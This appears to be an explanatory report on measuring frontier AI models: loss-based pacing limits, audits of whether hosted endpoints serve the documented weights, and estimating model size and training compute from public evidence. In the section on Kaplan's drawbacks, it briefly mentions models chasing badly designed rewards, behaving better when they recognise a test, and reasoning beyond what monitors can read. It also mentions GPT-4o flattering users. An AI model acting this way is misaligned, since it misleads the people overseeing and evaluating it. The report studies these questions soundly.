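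The choice of text would still matter. Code contains many predictable brackets and repeated names, and one company's code may be more predictable than another's. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) divided their test data into 546 domains because a single average can hide large differences between kinds of text. A fair comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic would need the same private text for both. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could create such a text fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

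Until then, outsiders can compare only the shape of each curve, and both became steeper in 2026.

### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Pachocki proposed using loss and other measurements to set limits as well as to record progress. Developers would agree not to cross these limits until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three drawbacks of using it as a limit.

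The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan sets OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. (The unofficial summary *Epoch AI* warns that these aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's public scores, because Anthropic added many private benchmarks.)

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
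| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch AI's public index also ranks o3 above GPT-4.5, at 147 to 137, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's private tests.

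Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Larger differences in loss are still informative. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, has by far the lowest loss in the table and the highest score.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without harming the finished product, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or by adding a second training objective. Customers would have no reason to complain, because they don't pay for low pretraining loss. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable but have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z. They expect auditors to catch tricks this crude but worry about subtler ones. Even so, they support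 a limit on loss as part of a wider set of rules.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores, and Anthropic runs thousands of training environments in which such mistakes can occur. As evidence, Kaplan compares four recent Claude models that entered post-training at about the same time. The models with stronger pretraining did better on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

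Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it comes from only four models. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it recognized the test. Pachocki worries that stronger pretraining could instead make models harder to monitor, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that risk but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

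## Is the documented model the one that users reach?

People who use a hosted AI service often reach a model that differs from the documented one. A model card describes one set of weights, but the service may run a newer version of them, store them with fewer bits, or send some requests to another model. Most of these changes are ordinary engineering, but outsiders rarely have a reliable way to detect them.

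### From the weights to the product

Developers often change a model's weights without changing its name. In spring 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o that flattered users too much, and soon withdrew it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes this episode and also says that its scores for older models may differ slightly from those published at launch, because OpenAI tests the latest version of each. A benchmark score for a closed model should therefore be reported with a date as well as the model's name.

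During the same episode, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt, the instructions that a provider places ahead of every conversation. Changing the prompt doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI considers system prompts easy to modify but less powerful than further training.

Providers also add tools and filters. ChatGPT can search the web by default, while many requests through OpenAI's API don't use search, so the same weights may produce a correct answer in ChatGPT and a wrong one through the API. A filter is a separate program, sometimes a model itself, that blocks certain requests or answers.

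A company that hosts an open-weight model can quantize it further than the developer did, and customers may never learn of the change. Going from 16 bits per parameter to 8 halves the memory needed for the weights, so the company needs fewer chips.

| Change | Effect on the parameters | Does the published count still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| New version under the same name | New values, usually the same number | Usually |
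| Further quantization | Less precise values | Yes, but the memory estimate doesn't |
| System prompt or tools | None | Yes |
| Filter | None in the main model | Yes, but a filter may have parameters of its own |
| Routing | A different model may answer | Only for some requests |

### Routing in GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, a router in ChatGPT chose between the fast model (gpt-5-main) and the reasoning model (gpt-5-thinking) based on the type of conversation, the difficulty of the question, the need for tools and whether the user explicitly asked it to think hard. Once a user reached the usage limit, a "mini" version of each model took over. Developers could also use an even smaller "nano" version through the API. A sixth label, gpt-5-thinking-pro, referred to gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses extra compute in parallel on each answer.

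That makes five models and six labels under one product name, and OpenAI hasn't published the size of any of them. Even if it had, the average number of parameters used per token would be hard to calculate. Suppose a router sends 80% of messages to a model with 50 billion active parameters and 20% to one with 200 billion. If all answers are equally long, the average is 80 billion. If the larger model writes ten times as much text per answer because it reasons first, the average rises to about 157 billion. OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand, so the share of messages sent to each model could change even if the models didn't.

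OpenAI tested the models without web access on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of them correctly, gpt-5-main 46%, gpt-5-thinking-mini 22% and gpt-5-thinking-nano 11%. A user who reached the limit could drop from gpt-5-thinking to gpt-5-thinking-mini in the middle of a conversation, although web search probably narrows the gap in practice. The system card mainly covers gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, with results for the other models in an appendix. OpenAI didn't repeat its safety tests for the "pro" setting because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a good enough guide.

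*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* argues that this way of presenting GPT-5 makes it unclear what "the model" is, since OpenAI describes routing, service tiers and safety training all as parts of it. OpenAI said in the system card it planned to merge the models into one in the near future, but a single model wouldn't remove the problem entirely. The later GPT-5.4 lets users choose its reasoning effort, so two people using the same weights can get very different amounts of computation.

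Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, are two products with the same parameters, so a parameter count would describe both correctly but wouldn't distinguish them.

### A statistical test for hosted models

With an open-weight model, outsiders can run the official weights themselves and compare the results with a provider's. They can't just check whether the two texts match, because a language model normally picks each token partly at random and so gives different answers to the same prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that allows for this. It has five steps:

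1. The auditor chooses some prompts. The main set had 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. The auditor collects about ten answers per prompt from the official weights and ten from the provider, with the same settings.
3. For each prompt, the auditor compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same character. This gives three averages: A for pairs of official answers, B for pairs of the provider's answers and C for mixed pairs.
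4. The distance between the two models is A + B − 2C.
5. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the auditor repeatedly draws two sets of answers from the official weights and calculates the distance between those. If the provider's distance is larger than 99% of these, the test rejects the idea that the models are the same.

Suppose A and B are both 12 and C is 8. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 16 = 8. If the provider were using the official weights, all three averages would be close to 12 and the distance would be close to zero.

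In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints, each of which was one model at one provider, and 11 failed. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. An endpoint passed if it matched either the full-precision weights or a 16-bit copy. The researchers ran each test ten times and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the runs rejected it, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

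| Provider | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together.ai | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

The true number may have been higher, because the researchers tested the 70-billion-parameter models only on the Wikipedia snippets. They also gave the 8-billion-parameter models longer coding and chat tasks, and three of the 11 flagged endpoints had passed on the snippets and failed only on the longer tasks.

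A flag shows that the output differs but not why. The provider may have quantized the model, trained it further, added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written) or implemented a sampling setting incorrectly. The output of Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from that of the official weights as the output of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The published examples suggest that Perplexity's version gave less varied answers, which a lower randomness setting could cause. Asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it named the same publisher and year in all three examples, while the official weights gave a different answer each time.

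Only two of the nine providers had disclosed a change that could affect output. Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for similar requests, and Together.ai mentioned quantization. Together.ai still passed every test, perhaps because its quantization was too mild to detect. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

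Audits of this kind are cheap. The most expensive test in the study cost $0.93, and all three tests of the cheapest endpoint together cost less than two cents.

### What tests of text miss

Before the audit, Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered themselves. It detected quantization and watermarking in a median of 77.4% of trials. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected when a model from another family had been substituted. It detected a swap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B only 75% of the time, though this is the swap that a customer paying for the larger model would most want to detect.

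Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained classifiers to tell the text of four models from the text of their eight-bit quantized copies, using 10,000 samples from each version. Every classifier was right between 48% and 52% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling apart unrelated models and 80% for models of different sizes in the same series.

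They also tried the test from *Model Equality Testing*. On smaller models it missed quantization more than 80% of the time, and usually about 95%, which is no better than chance because the researchers had set the test to raise a false alarm in 5% of cases. It did better on larger models, but fell back to chance when the researchers mixed in genuine answers so that only a fifth came from the eight-bit copy. These results are hard to reconcile with the median of 77.4%, although that figure also covers four-bit copies and watermarks, which may be easier to detect.

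Other checks were no more reliable:

- **Benchmarks.** Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU and its eight-bit copy 77.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the copy scored higher.
- **Asking the model.** Models could often name their family but gave reliable answers about their parameter count or quantization less than 5% of the time. A system prompt could also make most of them claim to be another company's model.
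- **Exact matching.** Users can turn off the random choice of tokens, which should in theory make the same model give the same text every time. Across 100 prompts, no provider's output exactly matched the researchers' own copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

A model's token probabilities are more sensitive than its text to small changes in the model. But in March 2025, Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic and Mistral didn't provide these probabilities, and most other providers gave only a few per token. Even where they are available, a dishonest provider could recognize an auditor's prompts and send only those to the genuine model.

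Closed models are harder still to check, because nobody outside the developer has the official weights. An auditor can compare today's answers with last month's, or a reseller's answers with those from the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) made the second comparison for three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave significantly different answers from OpenAI's on mathematics and science questions. The researchers caution that passing the test wouldn't certify a reseller as honest, since it covers only the answers they collected. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also covers resellers that replace the model for only some requests. In its benchmark of 16 models from 10 families, auditors estimate the share of requests that a substitute answered.

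### Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard

A documented model can also differ at launch from the one that earned its headline score. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Meta attributed the score to "an experimental chat version" in its launch text, which Willison reproduced. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta released different weights to the public, and users noticed that the public model lacked the leaderboard version's chatty, emoji-filled style.

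LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that people had voted on. In these, the experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena tightened its rules and said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters. Several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did better than the public version when LMArena tested it, according to AiNews.

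Meta replied that it had optimized the experimental version for conversation and that it often tries out different variants. It had also put the word "Experimental" in the model's name on the leaderboard, so it hadn't hidden the difference. But a reader who saw the score beside the name Llama 4 Maverick would naturally have assumed it applied to the weights Meta had released. The reader couldn't have spotted the difference from the parameter count, since further training for chat normally leaves it unchanged.

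### Cursor's Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without saying that it had started from another company's model. Users found references to Kimi and asked for an explanation. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the total training compute went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

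In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor therefore had permission to use the model, and the problem was with disclosure.

The admission also lets outsiders infer the size and design of Composer 2, a closed product. Unless Cursor changed the architecture, both are the same as in Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can inspect. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor also used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had used on the base, so an estimate of Composer 2's compute based on Kimi K2.5 alone would be about a quarter of the true total.

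### Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen

Huawei released the weights of its 72-billion-parameter model Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a paper from a group calling itself the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of deriving the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, alleged that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer turns a smaller dense model into a mixture-of-experts model and trains it further.

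Upcycling mainly changes the feed-forward networks, so the researchers looked at attention. They measured the standard deviation of the values in each layer's attention matrices and compared how it rises and falls from layer to layer in the two models. A correlation of 1 would mean identical patterns. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927, while most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

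Two results support the method. It found similar patterns in a Qwen model that Alibaba is known to have upcycled from a smaller one. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, later ran it on a benchmark of model relationships, where it was right 99.6% of the time. But correlations within the Qwen family vary widely, from 0.4 to 0.9, and 0.927 is only slightly above that range. The correlation also isn't the probability that Huawei copied the model.

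A news report by Zhang (2025) describes another piece of evidence, a copyright notice in Huawei's code that names Alibaba's Qwen team. This suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, but a company can reuse the code for loading and running a model without taking the model's weights.

Huawei denied the accusation the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, the company said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips and had properly licensed and marked all open-source components. The accusers' analysis has since disappeared from GitHub, where they posted it. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu Pro MoE among models "of unclear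 origin", which seems fair given the public evidence.

### What open weights let outsiders check

The Pangu dispute was possible only because Huawei had released the weights, which let outsiders count a model's parameters, confirm its architecture and look for signs that it descends from another model. Zhang and Goldstein look for descent by comparing the tables that two models use to turn tokens into vectors. When two developers train models independently, the 500th number in one model's vectors has no particular relation to the 500th in the other's. But a model that starts from another's weights keeps most of the original arrangement of these numbers, even after extensive further training. The method finds the best match between the two arrangements and calculates how likely such a good match would be by chance.

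A version of the method that compares attention matrices correctly found that SOLAR-10.7B consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by its last 24. The main method found no significant relationship between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. Adding random noise to the weights is a poor way to hide a copy, because in tests the noise ruined the model long before it prevented detection.

Comparing weights this way can show that two models are related, but not how a whole family of models descended from one another. It also doesn't detect shared training data. When the researchers trained models on the same text from different random starting points, the method found no significant match, so it would probably miss distillation too. Outsiders can compare closed models only by their behaviour, such as whether two models give the same wrong answers.

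Public weights also don't show what a provider has loaded onto its servers. One possible remedy is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running. Cai and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B on a single NVIDIA H100. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by less than 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first token. Providers have to choose to offer such certificates, customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone has to publish a reliable identifier for the official weights. The EU's documentation form has a field for evidence of a model's authenticity. Without a certificate, an auditor can show that a provider's answers to 25 prompts were consistent with the official weights on a particular day, but the provider could switch to a smaller copy later.

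## How do researchers estimate size and training compute from public evidence?

When a developer publishes neither a model's size nor its training compute, researchers estimate them from indirect evidence, such as the chips the developer had, benchmark scores, prices and output speed. Epoch AI expects its best training-compute estimates to be within a factor of three of the true value and its weakest to be within a factor of about thirty.

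### Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database covers more than 3,500 models, going back to 1950. Epoch counts a model as notable if it beat the best previous result on a recognized benchmark, received more than 1,000 citations, was historically important, had over a million monthly users, or cost more than a million dollars to develop. An automated search looks for new models every week and staff add others by hand, so major models usually appear within two weeks of release.

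Epoch AI records a model's parameter count, dataset size or training compute if the developer has published it. Otherwise it estimates the figure if it can and explains the method in a note on the model's entry. The charts of training compute over time on its site leave out any model whose developer disclosed too little for even a rough estimate.

Each entry has one of three confidence grades. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents these methods, defines each grade as a 90% interval, meaning the true value should fall inside the range nine times out of ten.

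| Grade | Accurate to within a factor of | Range for an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Likely | 10 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | About 31 | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The grade applies to the least certain of an entry's three figures (parameters, dataset size and training compute). A model with an exact, published parameter count can therefore be graded Speculative because nobody knows how much compute its training took. Epoch AI's example of a Speculative estimate is GPT-4, whose compute figure relies on secondhand reports about the chips and the length of the training run. Epoch AI marks such models with a small question mark on its charts.

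Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Cursor's Composer 2, for example, got about three quarters of its compute after the base model was finished, so a reader who looked only at the main column could miss most of it.

### Counting operations or counting chips

Epoch AI has two main ways to estimate training compute. If the architecture and the amount of training data are public, it counts the operations, usually at six per active parameter per training token. It prefers this method because the alternative normally requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

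The alternative starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Large training runs typically reach only 30 to 50%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI said that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days (a V100 is an older NVIDIA chip). A V100 can do up to 125 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. OpenAI didn't state the number format or the utilization, so Epoch AI assumed 16 bits and 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is:

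2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

At 50% utilization the result would be 1.35 × 10²², or two thirds more. A wrong guess about the number format can change the estimate even more. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained on a single V100 for a week, but its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. Epoch AI says these missing details could change the estimate by a factor of four.

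Epoch AI counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Recent chips can do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so a developer that switches from 16 bits to 8 will seem to use twice as much compute in the same number of chip-hours.

The two methods can give quite different answers for the same model. OpenAI reported 2.1 million H100-hours for gpt-oss-120b. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second, so at 30 to 50% utilization, the chips did between 2.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI disclosed only that it trained the model on "trillions" of tokens. To reach that total with 5.1 billion active parameters, the model would need 74 to 124 trillion.

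Thompson (2026), an independent analyst who maintains a table of more than 800 models, lists 30 trillion training tokens for gpt-oss-120b. That implies 9.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, while the estimate based on chip time is 2.5 to 4 times higher. If 30 trillion is right, either the chips ran at only about 12% utilization or much of the chip time went into reinforcement learning. Both explanations are plausible, and OpenAI's figures aren't enough to tell which is right, even though anyone can download the model.

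When neither method works, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It uses these curves to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would normally have needed, then combines the results from many benchmarks with anything known about the developer's hardware. To test the curves, it leaves out some of the scores and checks that the estimates stay reasonable.

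This method overestimates compute for developers who need unusually little of it to reach a given score. Epoch AI tried to limit the problem for leading models of 2024 by fitting the curves only to models about as efficient as Llama 3 or better. But efficiency keeps improving. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues found, a curve fitted to year-old models would overestimate a new model's compute by a factor of six. Epoch AI also advises leaving these estimates out of studies of how compute affects benchmark scores, because the reasoning would be circular.

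### Estimating size from speed

Epoch AI can estimate a missing parameter count if the developer has described the model's layers. For the original 2017 transformer, this method gives 210 million parameters, and the published figure is 213 million. Developers of closed models rarely describe the layers, so outsiders estimate size from speed and price instead.

Chips have to read a model's active parameters from memory to write each token, so a service's writing speed puts an upper limit on the total size of those parameters. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, can read 576 terabytes per second, or 8 terabytes per second per chip, according to Epoch AI's *is a compute crunch coming*.

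Suppose a closed model writes 80 tokens per second for each user, and an outsider guesses that it runs on eight of these chips. Together the chips read 64 terabytes per second, so they can read 64 ÷ 80 = 0.8 terabytes per token. If the developer stores each parameter in eight bits, the limit is 800 billion parameters. But the outsider doesn't know any of these settings, and changing just one doubles or halves the answer.

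| Change to the guess | New limit |
|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | 400 billion |
| 4 bits per parameter | 1.6 trillion |
| Half of the reading is for the KV cache | 400 billion |
| 16 chips | 1.6 trillion |
| Speculative decoding yields two tokens per reading | 1.6 trillion |

The limit falls to 200 billion parameters with 16-bit storage and a large cache, and rises to 6.4 trillion with 4-bit storage, 16 chips and speculative decoding. The real model could also be far smaller than the limit, since a developer may choose to run a small model slowly.

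When a mixture-of-experts model serves many users at once, their tokens together use nearly every expert, so the model's generation speed constrains estimates of its total parameter count more than estimates of its active parameter count.

In *token economics*, jianyuh (2026) explains that the cost of computation limits a model's active parameters, while its total parameters have to fit in the memory of one group of closely linked chips. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory. If caches take up half, the rest can hold 6.7 trillion parameters at eight bits each, or 13.4 trillion at four.

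A developer may have good reasons to stay well below this limit. Adding experts brings diminishing returns and uses memory that could otherwise hold users' caches. In one comparison that jianyuh cites, a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters was only about as good as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters.

### Estimating size from price

The price of input tokens is better evidence of a model's active parameter count. Chips process all the tokens of a prompt together, so they read the weights far less often per token, and the cost depends mostly on the arithmetic. An outsider can therefore work backwards from the price to the number of operations, and then divide by two to get the active parameters:

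active parameters ≈ price per token × (1 − profit margin) × operations per dollar ÷ 2

Suppose a developer charges $1 per million input tokens and keeps half as profit. Its chips cost $3 an hour, have a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second and run at 40% utilization. A dollar then buys 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The developer spends 50 cents on each million tokens, which pays for 1.2 trillion operations per token, so the model has about 600 billion active parameters.

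| Assumption | Starting value | Changed to | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit margin | 50% | 80% | 240 billion |
| Utilization | 40% | 60% | 900 billion |
| Number format | 8 bits | 16 bits | 300 billion |
| Cost of a chip | $3 an hour | $2 an hour | 900 billion |

Getting two of these assumptions wrong can easily throw the estimate off by a factor of four or five. For example, an 80% margin and 16-bit arithmetic would together reduce it to 120 billion. The margin is probably the hardest to guess, because a developer can set its price according to what customers will pay. Thompson finds that some laboratories charge close to cost while others add a substantial profit, and therefore treats price as only one of several inputs.

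The cost of output tokens also depends on an unknown batch size, which is the number of users whose tokens the chips process at once. If a model's weights fill one terabyte, eight of the chips in the speed example can read them 64 times a second. At $24 an hour for all eight chips, each reading costs about a hundredth of a cent. Ignoring caches, a million output tokens cost $3.26 if 32 users share each reading and $0.81 if 128 users do.

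Each user gets 64 tokens per second whether the batch size is 32 or 128, so an outsider can't infer the batch size from the speed. Someone who assumes 128 when the true figure is 32 will conclude from the cost that the model is four times its actual size.

Epoch AI needed similar calculations for its study of whether the world will run short of AI chips. It used Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot, because little is known about the architecture of closed models. Epoch AI cautions that its results depend on the choice of model, the number format and the settings for speculative decoding.

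### Grok 3 and Grok 4

Outsiders can rarely check their estimates of a closed model's size, because developers seldom disclose it later. xAI's Grok models are an exception. In July 2025, Thompson's table listed both Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 3 trillion parameters. On 15 November, in a statement Thompson quotes, xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the two "are based on a 3 trillion parameter model" and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion.

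The two exact matches are a success for the method, but they are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Thompson relied on xAI's statements that Grok 4 was an upgrade in post-training and not a newly pretrained model, so the estimate for Grok 4 largely followed from the one for Grok 3. Hitting the exact number also took some luck. Thompson says that a listed figure of 2 trillion means roughly 1 to 3 trillion, and the same proportional margin around 3 trillion would run from 1.5 to 4.5 trillion.

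xAI was also an easier target than most developers because it had disclosed that its Colossus data centre had more than 100,000 H100s. Thompson used that figure along with benchmark results. Thompson also has private contacts at several laboratories, and what they say directly shapes some entries in the table. The published reasoning for the Grok figures doesn't mention any such tip, but readers can't check how much private information contributed.

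Thompson also picked this example to illustrate the method, so a fairer test would include every estimate in the table that a developer later confirmed or contradicted. Musk didn't say whether he meant total or active parameters, although 3 trillion makes much more sense as a total.

A correct size doesn't guarantee a correct figure for training compute. Thompson first estimates the amount of training data from the estimated parameter count and a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, then adjusts for other evidence. Compute is proportional to both parameters and tokens, so without those adjustments, a parameter estimate that is double the true value also doubles the token estimate and makes the compute estimate four times too high.

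### Anthropic's statement on training compute

Anthropic has corrected outside estimates of its training compute at least twice. In one case, the company told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Mollick added a note about this to an article, and Willison (2025) quoted the note that March.

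Researchers can roughly estimate training compute from cost. If Anthropic paid $30 million at $2 per H100-hour, it got 15 million H100-hours. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, that is about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a quarter of 10²⁶. The exact cost and the real hourly price are unknown, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The broader correction came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in some cases considerably less, and that outsiders generally overestimated the figure. Some of the models below 10²⁶ had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive downside to disclosing this but thought the issue had become too important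 to keep private, partly because some laws use training compute as a threshold. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan repeated the statement in an article the same day.

Anthropic gave no total for any individual model and didn't explain its accounting method. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figures include post-training and reinforcement learning. That still leaves several questions open:

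- whether the operations were 8-bit, 16-bit or a mixture
- whether the figures include the compute used to write synthetic training data or to run a teacher model
- how Anthropic counted models that share a pretrained base, since it could charge the full cost of the base to each of them or only to the first

The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. backslashN said the statement was about Anthropic's "frontier models, for the most part". Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI hardware on the same forum, replied that the statement covers all the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

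Anthropic says outsiders' estimates are typically too high, which suggests a systematic mistake rather than random error. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, although he can't see their data. If he is right, compute estimates based on Claude's benchmark scores will be too high, as will those that assume a leading model needs a leading share of the chips. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run.

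The statement doesn't prove that any published range was wrong. If an outsider had estimated a model's training compute at 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with Epoch AI's lowest confidence grade, a true value of 3 × 10²⁵ would still fall well inside the estimate's range.

### Nesov's revision for Claude Opus 4.x

Nesov revised an estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series the day after Anthropic's statement. The original estimate started from about 50,000 H100s, which would do about 3 × 10²⁶ eight-bit operations in three months at 40% utilization.

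To get from compute to size, Nesov assumed that Anthropic had chosen the most efficient balance between parameters and data. For a mixture-of-experts model that uses an eighth of its parameters per token, Nesov put this at 120 training tokens per active parameter. With N active parameters, the usual formula becomes:

training compute = 6 × N × 120N = 720N²

Setting this equal to 3 × 10²⁶ gives about 650 billion active parameters.

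Nesov took Anthropic's statement to suggest that some Opus models, probably including versions 4.5 to 4.8, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Nesov then considered the case where the true compute was a quarter of the original guess, or about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because compute is proportional to the square of model size, this would halve the estimated size to about 325 billion parameters.

But a model half the size should cost half as much to run, which didn't fit the estimates of Anthropic's profit margins that Nesov was using. The numbers would fit only if the chips serving the model ran at about 30% utilization, rather than the 60 to 70% Nesov had assumed. As a compromise, Nesov changed several assumptions by smaller amounts.

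| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used for pretraining | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |
| Number format in training | 8 bits | 16 bits |
| Pretraining compute | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | About 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilization when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |

Compute falls fourfold because there are half as many chips and each does half as many operations per second. With 60 tokens per parameter, the formula for training compute becomes 360N², where N is the number of parameters. Solving for N gives about 456 billion parameters.

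Anthropic's prices and margins fit the old and new estimates about equally well, because both estimates imply a similar chip time per token. Chip time per token is proportional to the active parameters divided by the utilization. In arbitrary units, that is 650 ÷ 0.65 = 1,000 for the old estimate and 450 ÷ 0.4 = 1,125 for the new one.

The new figure is still a guess, because Anthropic didn't say that the Opus 4 models were among those below 10²⁶, and a different mix of changes would have produced a different size. Nesov had already revised another forecast on the same basis, cutting the compute for the first pretraining run of a 2027 frontier model from 6 × 10²⁷ eight-bit operations to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ sixteen-bit operations.

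### How estimates lose their error bars

People who repeat an estimate often leave out its uncertainty. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's o1 had about 200 billion total parameters and added that the figure "could easily be off by a factor of 2". Thompson, who had arrived at the same number, keeps the uncertainty by quoting Erdil's warning in full and giving the range as 100 to 400 billion.

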